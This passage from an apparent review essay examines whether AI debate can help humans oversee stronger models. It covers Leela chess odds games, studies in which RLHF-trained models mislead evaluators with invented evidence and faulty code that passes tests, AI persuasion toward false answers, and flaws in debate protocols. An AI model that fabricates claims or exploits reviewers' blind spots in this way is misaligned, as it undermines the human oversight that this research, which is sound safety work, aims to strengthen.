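Other factors favour the humans. Twelve of the 17 players who faced rook odds in Jerusalem were between 12 and 23, an age at which official ratings tend to lag behind real strength. Benjamin won two of his first three games against Leela and none of the last five, in which it examined more positions. The volunteers keep changing the networks, the search and the hardware, so results from different months come from different versions of the program.

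People also learn how to play against these machines. Xiong had a losing score on the first day of the challenge and finished at 20 to 14, and he credited practice in one-minute games against the version without a queen. David Navara, a grandmaster who did very well against an early version in 2024, followed a few rules, such as keeping the king safe, exchanging queens and avoiding complications. In *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy*, a player who goes by ArnieChipmunk describes using trial and error to find an opening that Leela handled badly, an eighteenth-century gambit with a terrible reputation. Another enthusiast drew 5 of 14 games against Leela without a rook by closing the position completely and moving the king back and forth.

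*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* uses rock-paper-scissors to explain why such counter-strategies exist. A player who picks at random can't be exploited but can't exploit anyone either, while one who always plays paper against an opponent who favors rock can be beaten with scissors. Leela avoids exchanges and heads for strange positions because that works on typical human players, so an atypical player can punish it. The volunteers could exploit Leela in turn. Leela learned from a mixture of many people's games, and *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that a version fitted to one player's past games might find that player's likely mistakes.

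### What chess adds, and what it leaves out

A player facing Leela sees the whole board, with nothing like a faint pattern that escapes notice, and usually knows that an extra rook should win. The games show that even experts with years of training make mistakes when reasoning several moves ahead, which the image experiments could not show.

Chess also weakens the argument that an attacker can find only the weaknesses it shares with its victim. Leela's traps don't need to work on Leela itself. Joshi's measurements show that an ordinary deep search detects them, which is why the volunteers had to build a weaker opponent into Leela. Leela's model of human mistakes comes from networks that imitate human games, even though Leela chooses its own moves by a search that no human could carry out. In the search model for arguments, the correlation between a surrogate and real readers limited what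 an attacker could gain, and chess suggests that this correlation can become high with enough records of human choices.

However, a player has to find a good move every time and can't take one back, while a judge gives one verdict, can reread everything first, and can recover from misreading a step. Beating Leela when it had given a queen for a knight took more than 70 moves on average. If a player had a 1 per cent chance of a fatal error on each move, independently of the others, the chance of getting through 70 moves without one would be $0.99^{70}$, about 49 per cent.

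Chess players also don't have to judge a claim. Leela can win from a worse position without convincing its opponent that the position is better, so a good player can lose a won game without ever being wrong about who was winning.

Most importantly, the human plays alone. The rules of the $300 challenge barred anyone suspected of using another chess program, because a strong program could easily guide almost any player with such an advantage to a win. In a debate, Alice's job is to give that kind of help.

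## Text optimised to persuade human evaluators

Bob has an opponent in a debate, but much of the text that AI systems write reaches people with nobody arguing back. One version of this is what debate researchers call consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an assigned answer. A far more common version is the training of ordinary chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the developers adjust the chatbot to score well with the reward model. Dezfouli and colleagues built their adversary in a similar way, by fitting a surrogate to people's choices and optimising a machine against it. Chatbot developers, however, want good answers and hope that high ratings indicate them.

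### Training on human approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training makes wrong answers more convincing. In one task, a small language model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or word fragments) by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Evaluators did not see the answer keys for either task. Several people with no time limit had determined the correct answers to the reading questions, and the programming problems had about 34 tests each on average.

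For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on human judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' replies. They had too few ratings of programs to train a reward model for those, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. This crude reward agreed with a human evaluator nearly as well as a second human did, with a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.63 between the two humans.

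Thirty-five freelancers judged the reading answers and ten students judged the programs, without knowing whether each output came from the model before or after RLHF. They had 3 minutes per reading question and 10 per program, and earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
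|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The training barely improved the models' accuracy, so the higher approval did not reflect better work. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the evaluators were not simply facing harder questions. With the first reward model, their verdicts after RLHF were wrong 58.5 per cent of the time, which is worse than the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

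Before RLHF, the model also invented evidence for wrong answers, but some of it was irrelevant, and the model could switch from defending one option to defending the other. After RLHF, its arguments were consistent and cited plausible figures. Its programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on running tests, and a faulty program could pass all the tests an evaluator wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for being correct instead, its remaining errors misled people far less often, so the problem came from rewarding approval rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

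The reading result applies to hurried readers, since nobody can read 5,000 tokens carefully in three minutes. Time pressure is less of a concern for the programming result, because evaluators had ten minutes and could run the code. Both models were also very small by current standards.

Later work found similar effects with other rewards. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with the top rating to more than 80 per cent, but in the same model it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes models rewarded only for changing a listener's beliefs. Before training, a model facing a stubborn listener made up about one claim per game, and after 100 training steps it made up more than six. The listeners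 were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have believed the made-up claims.

### Persuasion on questions with known answers

RLHF produced misleading text as a by-product. In other studies, researchers tell a model which answer to argue for and count how many people it persuades. Many of these studies concern political opinions, where a change of mind need not be a mistake, so quizzes with correct answers provide better evidence about errors.

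Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, gave 888 people a ten-question quiz with two options per question. Some took it alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either one of 354 paid people or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic. On each question, the researchers randomly told the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for winning people over. The quiz takers' accuracy was:

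| Persuader | Arguing for the right answer | Arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2 per cent right. The model's arguments for wrong answers therefore lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points, almost twice as much as the paid humans' arguments did. A follow-up with DeepSeek v3 found a drop of 17.5 points.

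The probit model from the image experiments puts these effects on a rough common scale. A fall from 70.2 to 55.1 per cent corresponds to a shift of about 0.40 standard deviations, and the first row of the RLHF table to a shift of about 0.62. The faintest image perturbations produced a shift of about 0.05. The openly presented arguments therefore moved people roughly ten times as far as the barely visible image patterns, and towards answers that were certainly wrong.

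People became somewhat harder to mislead as the quiz went on. The share who followed Claude fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question when it argued for wrong answers, but did not fall significantly when it argued for right ones. People who had once stayed confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it followed Claude less often afterwards.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong et al., 2026) studied this kind of learning directly. Students answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The model argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, depending on the student. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others never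 did. The table gives the share of students who adopted the model's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Student's own answer to the fifth question | Told the right answers? | Model right in all four earlier conversations | Model wrong in all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure (Experiment 1, 123 students) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure (Experiment 2, 128 students) | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct (Experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
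| Confident and correct (Experiment 3) | No | 38% | 48% |

Students who never learned the right answers trusted a model about equally whether it had misled them four times or been right four times. The 10-point gap in the bottom row is not statistically significant. People rating AI output are usually in a similar position to these students, since anyone who already had the right answers would need ratings less.

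In the third experiment, some students received only a one-line hint that named the answer. Of these, 17 per cent were persuaded, compared with 42 per cent of those who had a conversation with the model, so some of the effect comes from deference, but most of it comes from what the model says.

When students were unsure, the model persuaded them of false answers as easily as true ones. In the first conversation, when they felt sure of their answer and the model had no track record, it persuaded 84 per cent of the students it disagreed with when it was right and 57 per cent when it was wrong. Telling the truth seems to help mainly with listeners who already have a firm view, perhaps because they know more. Conversations in the first experiment lasted 1.2 minutes on average, although students could take five, so these results concern only short discussions.

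Conspiracy theories can be used to test longer arguments about claims that are nearly all false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a theory they were unsure about, and a language model then argued for or against it. GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 points when it argued against. The two effects did not differ significantly in size.

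The researchers then told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Its case against the theories worked about as well as before, but its case for them raised belief by only 4.6 points. In about 15 per cent of those conversations, it didn't make the case and often argued the opposite. Some of the effect survived because true facts can mislead when a speaker selects them carefully. Even without the instruction, the quarter of GPT-4o's conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by 11.5 points. A judge who checked each statement separately might therefore find little wrong with a misleading case.

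After GPT-4o had argued for a theory, a second conversation that rebutted the false claims lowered belief by 15.4 points, to slightly below its level before the first conversation. In terms of the earlier calculation about Bob, the first conversation's effect looks more like a false first impression than a tilt on every piece of evidence, since new evidence could undo it. But the correction came immediately, from a model with access to the false claims, and no one defended them.

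### What makes the text persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025) is the largest study of what makes AI persuasive. It had 19 language models talk to 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues, and checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims. It measured political attitudes, so the changes it found are not errors of judgment, but its size makes it possible to separate explanations that smaller studies cannot separate.

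The study randomly assigned each model one of eight persuasion strategies. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the plain instruction. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion.

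Accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to supply information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent when it used other strategies. A model that has to produce 25 claims in one conversation may run out of good ones. The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told another model to make up information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive.

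Part of the same team tested the importance of quantity more directly in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared several models with elite competitive debaters, again on political issues. The models shifted opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the models to the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the models did no better than debaters who had practised against them. This result is another reason to use the short statements that Irving and colleagues proposed for debate.

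Readers had little sense of which claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with readers' feeling that the other side had lied or made things up. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, although that comparison is based on only 13 experimental conditions.

The evidence on confident wording is inconsistent. In the quiz study, Claude used more words like "completely" and "totally" than the human persuaders, which statistically accounted for part of its advantage. In the 2026 comparison with debaters, the models used fewer such words than the debaters and still won.

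Personal tailoring added surprisingly little in the 2025 study, which gave models people's initial opinions and the reasons for them, and in some versions also their age, gender and politics. Across three methods, the average gain was 0.4 points, and it never exceeded 1. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) calls personalisation decisive, citing an experiment by Francesco Salvi and others with 900 participants, in which GPT-4 with personal information had 81 per cent higher odds of persuading someone than a human without it. But because both the persuader and the information differed, that comparison can't show how much the information contributed. The larger 2025 study is better evidence, though it tested only modest personal details, not years of someone's messages and browsing.

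Misled readers in these experiments had reasons for their judgments. One evaluator who accepted a wrong answer in the RLHF study cited its statistics, which the model had made up. Nothing in the experiments resembled a hidden trigger, a phrase that changes a belief for no reason the reader could give. This fits the prediction that attacks on shared features would look like familiar persuasion taken further than usual. The cue in the evaluator's case was the number of specific facts, which a language model can supply for any conclusion.

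The effect was also widespread, as the same prediction implies. Depending on the task and the reward, 71 to 90 per cent of the evaluators in the RLHF study made more mistakes after the model's training.

However, these methods were unlikely to find a hidden trigger, if one exists. The reward models learned from many people, which averages out any weakness peculiar to one reader, and the searches stayed close to ordinary prose. In the 2025 study, for instance, a reward model chose the best of 12 or 20 fluent replies at each turn. This small version of Bob's search for the best argument gained 2.3 points for open models but only about 0.6 for the leading commercial ones. The researchers suggest that the commercial models' replies were too similar for choosing among them to help much.

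### Does persuasion keep improving?

Sceptics have good evidence that these effects are smaller in ordinary life. In the 2025 study, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's original effect remained after one month. In the 2026 comparison, the models' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate test, a model raised donations to a charity by much more than professional fundraisers did, but four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

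The experiments also paid people to have long political conversations, which few would otherwise seek out. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some studies find models more persuasive than people while others find the opposite, and attributes much of the difference to context.

Larger models were also modestly more persuasive in the 2025 study. A tenfold increase in training compute was associated with about 1.6 more points of persuasion, and a further 1.6 points should require another tenfold increase. Among commercial models, which also differed in their later training, the researchers found no reliable relationship between size and persuasiveness.

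Other evidence suggests that models will keep getting more persuasive by other means. Two versions of GPT-4o, apparently similar in size but with different later training, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points, more than the study's estimated gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found newer models more persuasive than real campaign advertisements, whereas earlier research had found older models about as persuasive as the advertisements. In the conspiracy experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points in 2026, about twice as much as GPT-4o, although the samples and instructions differed.

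Stronger models will not necessarily mislead people more, however. GPT-5.2, another model in that experiment, mostly refused to promote the theories and argued against them instead, lowering belief in them by 14 points. Developers can therefore make a strong model less willing to mislead, but this does not protect people from a model whose training rewards misleading them.

The sceptics' objections that persuasion fades and that the experimental conditions were artificial matter for elections, where a belief has to last until polling day, but much less for evaluators. A rating takes effect once it is recorded, and if it enters a training set, the model will learn from it even if the rater later has doubts. Evaluators also read long texts for pay, much as the people in these experiments did.

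### The mistakes that reviewers miss

The problem becomes more serious if AI systems do the research used to decide whether other AI systems are safe. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, including Irving (2026), consider a plan in which AI agents do alignment research (research on making AI systems do what people intend) and humans review it. The research would produce an estimate of how likely the next model is to covertly pursue a hidden goal. They argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work.

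Some research tasks have no test as clear as whether a proof is valid, and people make systematic errors in judging some of them. For example, a researcher may have to decide whether a model's honesty in a laboratory test is evidence of how it will behave when it could do real damage. Training on human approval penalises the mistakes that reviewers notice on such tasks, so the remaining mistakes are increasingly ones they overlook.

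Suppose 1,000 pieces of research contain 100 obvious mistakes, of which reviewers catch 90 per cent, and 100 subtle ones, of which they catch 10 per cent. Training a model to persuade these reviewers might remove mistakes in proportion to how often the reviewers catch them. Or it might leave the total unchanged but replace obvious mistakes with subtle ones.

| | Obvious mistakes | Subtle mistakes | Caught | Missed |
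|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Training removes the mistakes that reviewers catch | 10 | 90 | 18 | 82 |
| Training replaces them with subtle ones | 20 | 180 | 36 | 164 |

In either case, reviewers would see far fewer mistakes and might conclude that the research had improved. They would be right if training had removed mistakes, although they would catch only 18 per cent of those that remained. If training had instead replaced mistakes with ones that are harder to catch, reviewers would miss 64 per cent more mistakes than before. The RLHF study is closer to the second case, because the models gave about as many wrong answers as before and evaluators accepted more of them.

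Bowkis and colleagues add that AI agents may make mistakes no human would make, which reviewers don't know to look for. Agents built from the same model are also likely to make the same errors. If ten papers each suggest that a model is safe but rely on the same false assumption, they provide little more evidence than one paper. In most sciences, later experiments would eventually expose the assumption, but here a developer might release a dangerous model first.

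The paper presents an argument without measurements and acknowledges that many mistakes by current agents are fairly easy to catch. How far the argument applies depends on how much of the research lacks clear tests and how badly people judge that part. The experiments with students suggest that people who never learn the right answers may not notice that their judgment is failing.

Bowkis and colleagues see two ways forward. Agents trained on tasks that people can check might do equally well on tasks that people can't, but nobody can confirm this without a way to check the harder tasks. The alternative is scalable oversight, including debate, which breaks a hard question into parts that are easier to judge. Some of those parts would still call for difficult judgments, and they think debate still lacks a good method for combining pieces of evidence that may share the same error. To test possible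 remedies, they suggest using questions that experts can answer and other people can't, and measuring whether a procedure brings the non-experts closer to the right answer.

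## Debate before a human judge

In the image experiments, no one was there to warn viewers about the manipulation, such as the speckle on one of the two omelettes that nudged them toward "cat". In a debate, Alice can protect the judge by attacking Bob's argument and supplying whatever it leaves out before the judge decides. Readers in the one-sided persuasion studies had to do this for themselves.

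To measure how much an opponent helps, researchers need questions that the debaters can answer and the judge can't. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used hard questions about science-fiction stories. The judge, who had not read the story, had to choose between two answers. Two people who had read it argued for opposite answers and could reveal short passages, which the software marked as genuine quotes. Many of the 19 participants came from New York University's debate team. Judges chose the right answer 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent of the time in consultancy, where one person argued for a single answer that was correct in half the cases.

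Debate and consultancy had the same results when GPT-4 did the arguing. The judges' mistakes suggest why the arguer's skill might matter. In 46 per cent of mistakes in human debates, the debater arguing for the right answer had missed an argument or a piece of evidence that a better debater would have found. In consultancy, 52 per cent of mistakes came from consultants obscuring the relevant evidence, which a better consultant would do more often.

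*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) tested the effect of making AI debaters more persuasive. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and an automated judge chose one. This is a small-scale version of Bob's search for the best argument. With a perfect surrogate, picking the best of 16 would gain him about 1.8 standard deviations. But Alice got the same help, and the judges became more accurate, so the optimisation seems to have favoured the honest debater. Human judges also did better than AI judges in every format tested.

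Using stories somewhat favored debate in both results, because the answer was always in the text and a debater could settle many disputes by quoting it.

### Ten topics that few people know

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) did not use the hidden text in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They tested 507 people on ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about, such as the 3D printing of organs and the synthesis of mirror-image versions of biological molecules. Each person first chose between two general statements, for example that engineers have built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound, or that they have not. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of people with true and false beliefs.

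Each person then chose between two more specific statements. In the aircraft example, one was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The other was that it paid for exploratory research and gave up because the idea was not viable. People rated their confidence, then read a debate that two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 had written, with three turns each and at most 100 words a turn. The copy defending the true statement cited Concorde, which entered commercial service in 1976. Its opponent replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." People then answered again.

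In the consultancy condition, one copy argued for a single statement, which might be the false one, and the person could question it.

| | People | Right before | Right after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |

The last two columns are the best evidence that the debate helped. Of the 54 people who began with the wrong answer, 19 corrected it, while 4 of the 38 who began with the right answer abandoned it. If switches were equally likely in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in a thousand. The result remains significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.028). In consultancy, people abandoned right answers about as readily as wrong ones, yet their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale,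 compared with a rise from 58 to 68 after debate.

The final accuracy is less impressive, since someone guessing at random would get at least 53 of 92 questions right about one time in eleven. The nine-point lead over consultancy at the end could also be due to chance. The debate group had started with unusually low accuracy. People who began with a false general belief improved the most, from 20.0 to 44.4 per cent, but most of them were still wrong after reading a correct rebuttal. Nobody had optimised the debaters against human judges, so debaters trained to deceive people might do better. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no outside expert checked them.

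More confident judges were right more often. Among people who read debates, 61 per cent were right overall, compared with 74 per cent of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more. Developers who train a model on verdicts could discard those given with low confidence.

AI judges gained less from debate. When Carro and colleagues gave them no instructions about what to believe, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, a drop that was not quite significant. They report that *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which used tasks with checkable answers, found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

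### Judges who already lean one way

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19 as the topic for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* because many people have strong feelings about it. They recruited 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus and 34 sceptics to judge claims such as that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. GPT-4o argued either both sides or only one, using scientific sources, and the judges could ask questions. Sessions took about 11 minutes.

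Debate raised accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent. Consultancy changed it little, from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent, but many judges changed their answers. In the 140 sessions where the judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, the judge gave it up about half the time. Judges who accepted the consensus were especially likely to do so, and their accuracy fell by more than 7 points after consultancy. The sceptics improved with both methods, and debate's advantage among them was too small to be significant.

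In these experiments the consultant is wrong half the time, which makes consultancy easy to beat. A real AI system would usually give its best answer, which would often be right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested people with this more realistic adviser in *Confirmation Bias*. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. GPT-4 had answered 75 per cent of the questions correctly, and the freelancers knew it was usually but not always right. They estimated the probability of each answer three times: at the start, after seeing the model's answer, and after about 20 minutes of their own online research.

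People ended up right 74 per cent of the time. A group that also received research questions from GPT-4, meant to help them check its answer, was right 73 per cent of the time. Someone who always copied the model would have been right 75 per cent of the time and caught none of its mistakes.

Doing their own research made people more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. They looked for something that contradicted the model, found nothing and took that as support. One participant, who had found nothing to dispute a wrong answer, wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." In the earlier calculation about Bob, slightly tilting every piece of evidence made a judge more likely to be wrong the longer the judge thought. Something similar may have happened here, although nobody was trying to mislead the participants. Their research was still of some use,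 because they moved toward the model's answer less when it was wrong.

Nobody argued the other side over several turns, so the finding is not evidence against debate. A preliminary experiment by the same researchers came a little closer to testing it. People who chatted with GPT-3.5 got 69 per cent right, and people who also saw a short AI-written argument for each answer got 73 per cent. The model alone scored 75 per cent. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published method that had helped human judges do better than a leading model that advises them and picks its own answers. Until someone demonstrates such a method, debate's gains over consultancy may be due as much to a bad consultant as to the merits of debate.

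### More than one judge

Developers could also add judges. Suppose five judges are each wrong on 20 per cent of questions. If their mistakes are unrelated, a majority is wrong on about 6 per cent. If they all fail on the same questions, the majority is wrong on 20 per cent, just like one judge. Carro and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Konstantinos Voudouris and others (2026), who argue that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries might reduce the risk.

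A varied jury doesn't remove Irving's worry that trained debaters will steer toward the questions judges get wrong. In the example, such a jury still fails on 6 per cent of questions, so a debater would only have to search harder for those questions.

Carro and colleagues tested voting by grouping people who had read the same debate into threes. The majority was right 43.1 per cent of the time before the debate and 62.5 per cent after it, or 65.3 per cent when votes were weighted by confidence. Most of the majority's advantage over individuals probably comes from averaging out unrelated mistakes. About 59 per cent of individuals were right after reading a debate, and three independent judges at that level would form a correct majority about 63 per cent of the time. Discussing the debate for three to ten minutes did not improve people's accuracy, which was 63.0 per cent before the discussion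 and 62.2 per cent after it.

Panels of AI judges produced a more worrying result. The researchers told some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a true general belief about the topic and others to hold a false one, then had them discuss the debate. On three-judge panels, a lone judge with the correct view gave it up 25.8 per cent of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong view corrected it 17.7 per cent of the time. On seven-judge panels, the rates for minority judges were 16.5 and 8.6 per cent. Judges in a correct minority were therefore more likely to change their minds than those in a wrong one, even though they had been more confident.

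On panels that mixed different models with different invented backgrounds, the pattern reversed. With seven judges, 11.1 per cent of correct minority judges gave way to the majority and 27.8 per cent of wrong ones corrected themselves. The researchers can't tell whether the models or the backgrounds made the difference. They also suggest that judges told to hold a false belief may have stuck to that instruction more firmly. The experiment is not evidence that people yield in the same way, but it matters for the original proposal, in which a model trained to predict human verdicts decides most debates, because adding more copies of that model would do little good.

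### What the judge decides in a long debate

The debates in these experiments fit on a page or two, but the inventors of debate want to use it for questions whose full justification is too long for anyone to read. One debater supports a claim with several smaller claims, the opponent picks one to dispute, and they repeat this until the remaining disagreement is small enough for a person to settle. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving et al., 2025) illustrates this with a large software change. The opponent disputes what one function returns, then how the function uses a library, and finally which version of the library is installed, which the judge can simply look up.

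If every claim depends on ten smaller claims and the debate goes five levels down, the argument rests on 100,000 small questions, and the judge answers only one of them. Theorists model the judge as a function that takes a question and returns an answer with some randomness, since the same person might answer differently on another day.

In this model, as with the image perturbations, asking more people cancels random mistakes but not systematic ones. If judges tend to get a question wrong, the debaters have to reach the conclusion through other questions. For instance, if judges reliably misread official notices about passports, Alice could rely on the experience of recent applicants.

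Avoiding the questions that judges get wrong only works if another route to the truth exists and someone knows to take it. Irving proposes letting the opponent overrule a limited share of the judge's answers, which covers the case where nobody knows which answers are wrong. But the rules can't help if every route to the truth passes through questions that judges get wrong. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* therefore lists good human input among its assumptions.

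Wrong verdicts may do even more damage when developers use debate for training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who have to learn from verdicts what will convince the judge. In ordinary supervised learning, the learner is shown the answer to each question, and a few false answers do limited harm. If a fraction of 1 per cent of the answers are false, a good learner's error rate settles at around that fraction. In debate, the learner finds out only whether the judge accepted the argument.

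Lechner and colleagues construct problems that a learner can master after $d$ mistakes if the judge is always right. If the judge goes wrong in $k$ rounds, every learner makes a number of mistakes that grows at least in proportion to

$$d \times k.$$

With $d = 10$, 20 bad verdicts would lead to on the order of 200 mistakes, ignoring a constant factor. The error rate may never fall to the judge's own. The researchers designed these as worst cases, so they don't predict results on real questions. The paper also contains problems that opposing debaters can't learn at all but that cooperating ones learn after a fixed number of mistakes, so having debaters oppose each other is not always best.

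### Flaws that neither side can find

A debate can also fail when the judge makes no mistakes. Barnes and Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020), after experiments with human debaters. A dishonest debater can build an argument that everyone knows is wrong somewhere, but neither side can find the flaw.

Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers built by multiplying two primes. The dishonest debater wants to show that it is prime. In a slightly tidied version of the example, the debater picks a number $X$ and makes two claims:

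1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than $X$.
2. It has no prime factor between $X$ and its own square root.

Any number that isn't prime has a factor no larger than its square root, so if both claims hold, RSA-2048 is prime. The honest debater can prove that it isn't prime, using a standard test that doesn't reveal the factors. One of the claims must therefore be false, but the honest debater doesn't know which. A debater who always knew could find the smaller factor in about a thousand steps by repeatedly halving the range. When the judge asks which claim is wrong, the honest debater can only say that one of them is. The dishonest debater can likewise say that some step in the proof that the number isn't prime is wrong, without identifying it.

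Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate, since the honest debater could explain that factoring is hard and checking the proof is not. They found versions that were harder to dismiss in physics questions, such as one about icebergs. To build one, a debater picks a relevant smaller claim that would probably be true if the main answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true if the main answer is wrong. The debater assumes that claim, then repeats the process with others. After enough rounds, some of the assumptions are almost certainly false, though even the debater doesn't know which, and a few false assumptions are enough to argue for nearly anything.

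A calculation shows how little a perfect judge can do about this. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and the judge thinks it equally likely that the argument is sound and that it has exactly one flawed step. The judge checks $m$ steps at random, never makes a mistake, and finds nothing wrong. The probability that the argument has a flaw is now

$$\frac{1 - m/1000}{2 - m/1000}.$$

After the judge checks ten steps and finds no error, the probability that the argument is flawed has fallen only from 50 per cent to 49.7, and after 500 steps it is still 33 per cent. Deliberating longer over the first ten steps would not lower it further, because the judge had already got them right. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted only with arguments that are short enough to search, or robust enough to fail only if they contain many flaws. They think many important decisions don't have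 arguments like that.

### Making fragile arguments lose

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules so that nobody has to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, states how probable each one is. The prover then says that one of these probabilities is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. In the RSA example, the estimator could give each claim a probability of one half. The prover can't factor the number either, so it can't say which probability is wrong. The estimator wins if neither side can locate a flaw.

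The researchers prove that an honest estimator can, on average, beat a dishonest prover with a comparable amount of computation. Three of them found and corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of the paper.

The drawback is that some true arguments lose. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps, all correct and necessary. If an estimator calls each step 99.9 per cent likely and treats the steps as independent, it will give the whole proof only a 37 per cent chance of being right. It rejects a true conclusion even though each estimate is off by only a tenth of a percentage point, and the prover would have trouble showing that any single estimate was unreasonable. The protocol therefore guarantees success for an honest prover only if the prover has a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. One such argument is enough, and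 Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) say in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a post announcing the protocol, that one exists whenever there is enough independent evidence. They leave open how often real questions have that much evidence.

Barnes, commenting on the post, praised the mathematics but did not think it solved the original examples. The original difficulty was telling honest long arguments from dishonest ones. Rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated is safe, but it also rejects honest ones. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, asked what would happen if people systematically rated negatively worded claims as improbable. Irving agreed that such a bias could make the procedure unsafe before the rules of the debate came into play, and called it a big issue.

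*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Its example is a claim that counts as true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Suppose one debater says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of the 66 are misrepresented. Even an opponent who knows nothing about the papers has about a one in four chance of finding a lie by picking one of the 66 at random. If the debater says that 50 do, a single false entry is enough to reverse the result, and the opponent's chance of finding it may be only one in 50. The new rules let the opponent point out that this second argument is too fragile, and the debater who made it then loses.

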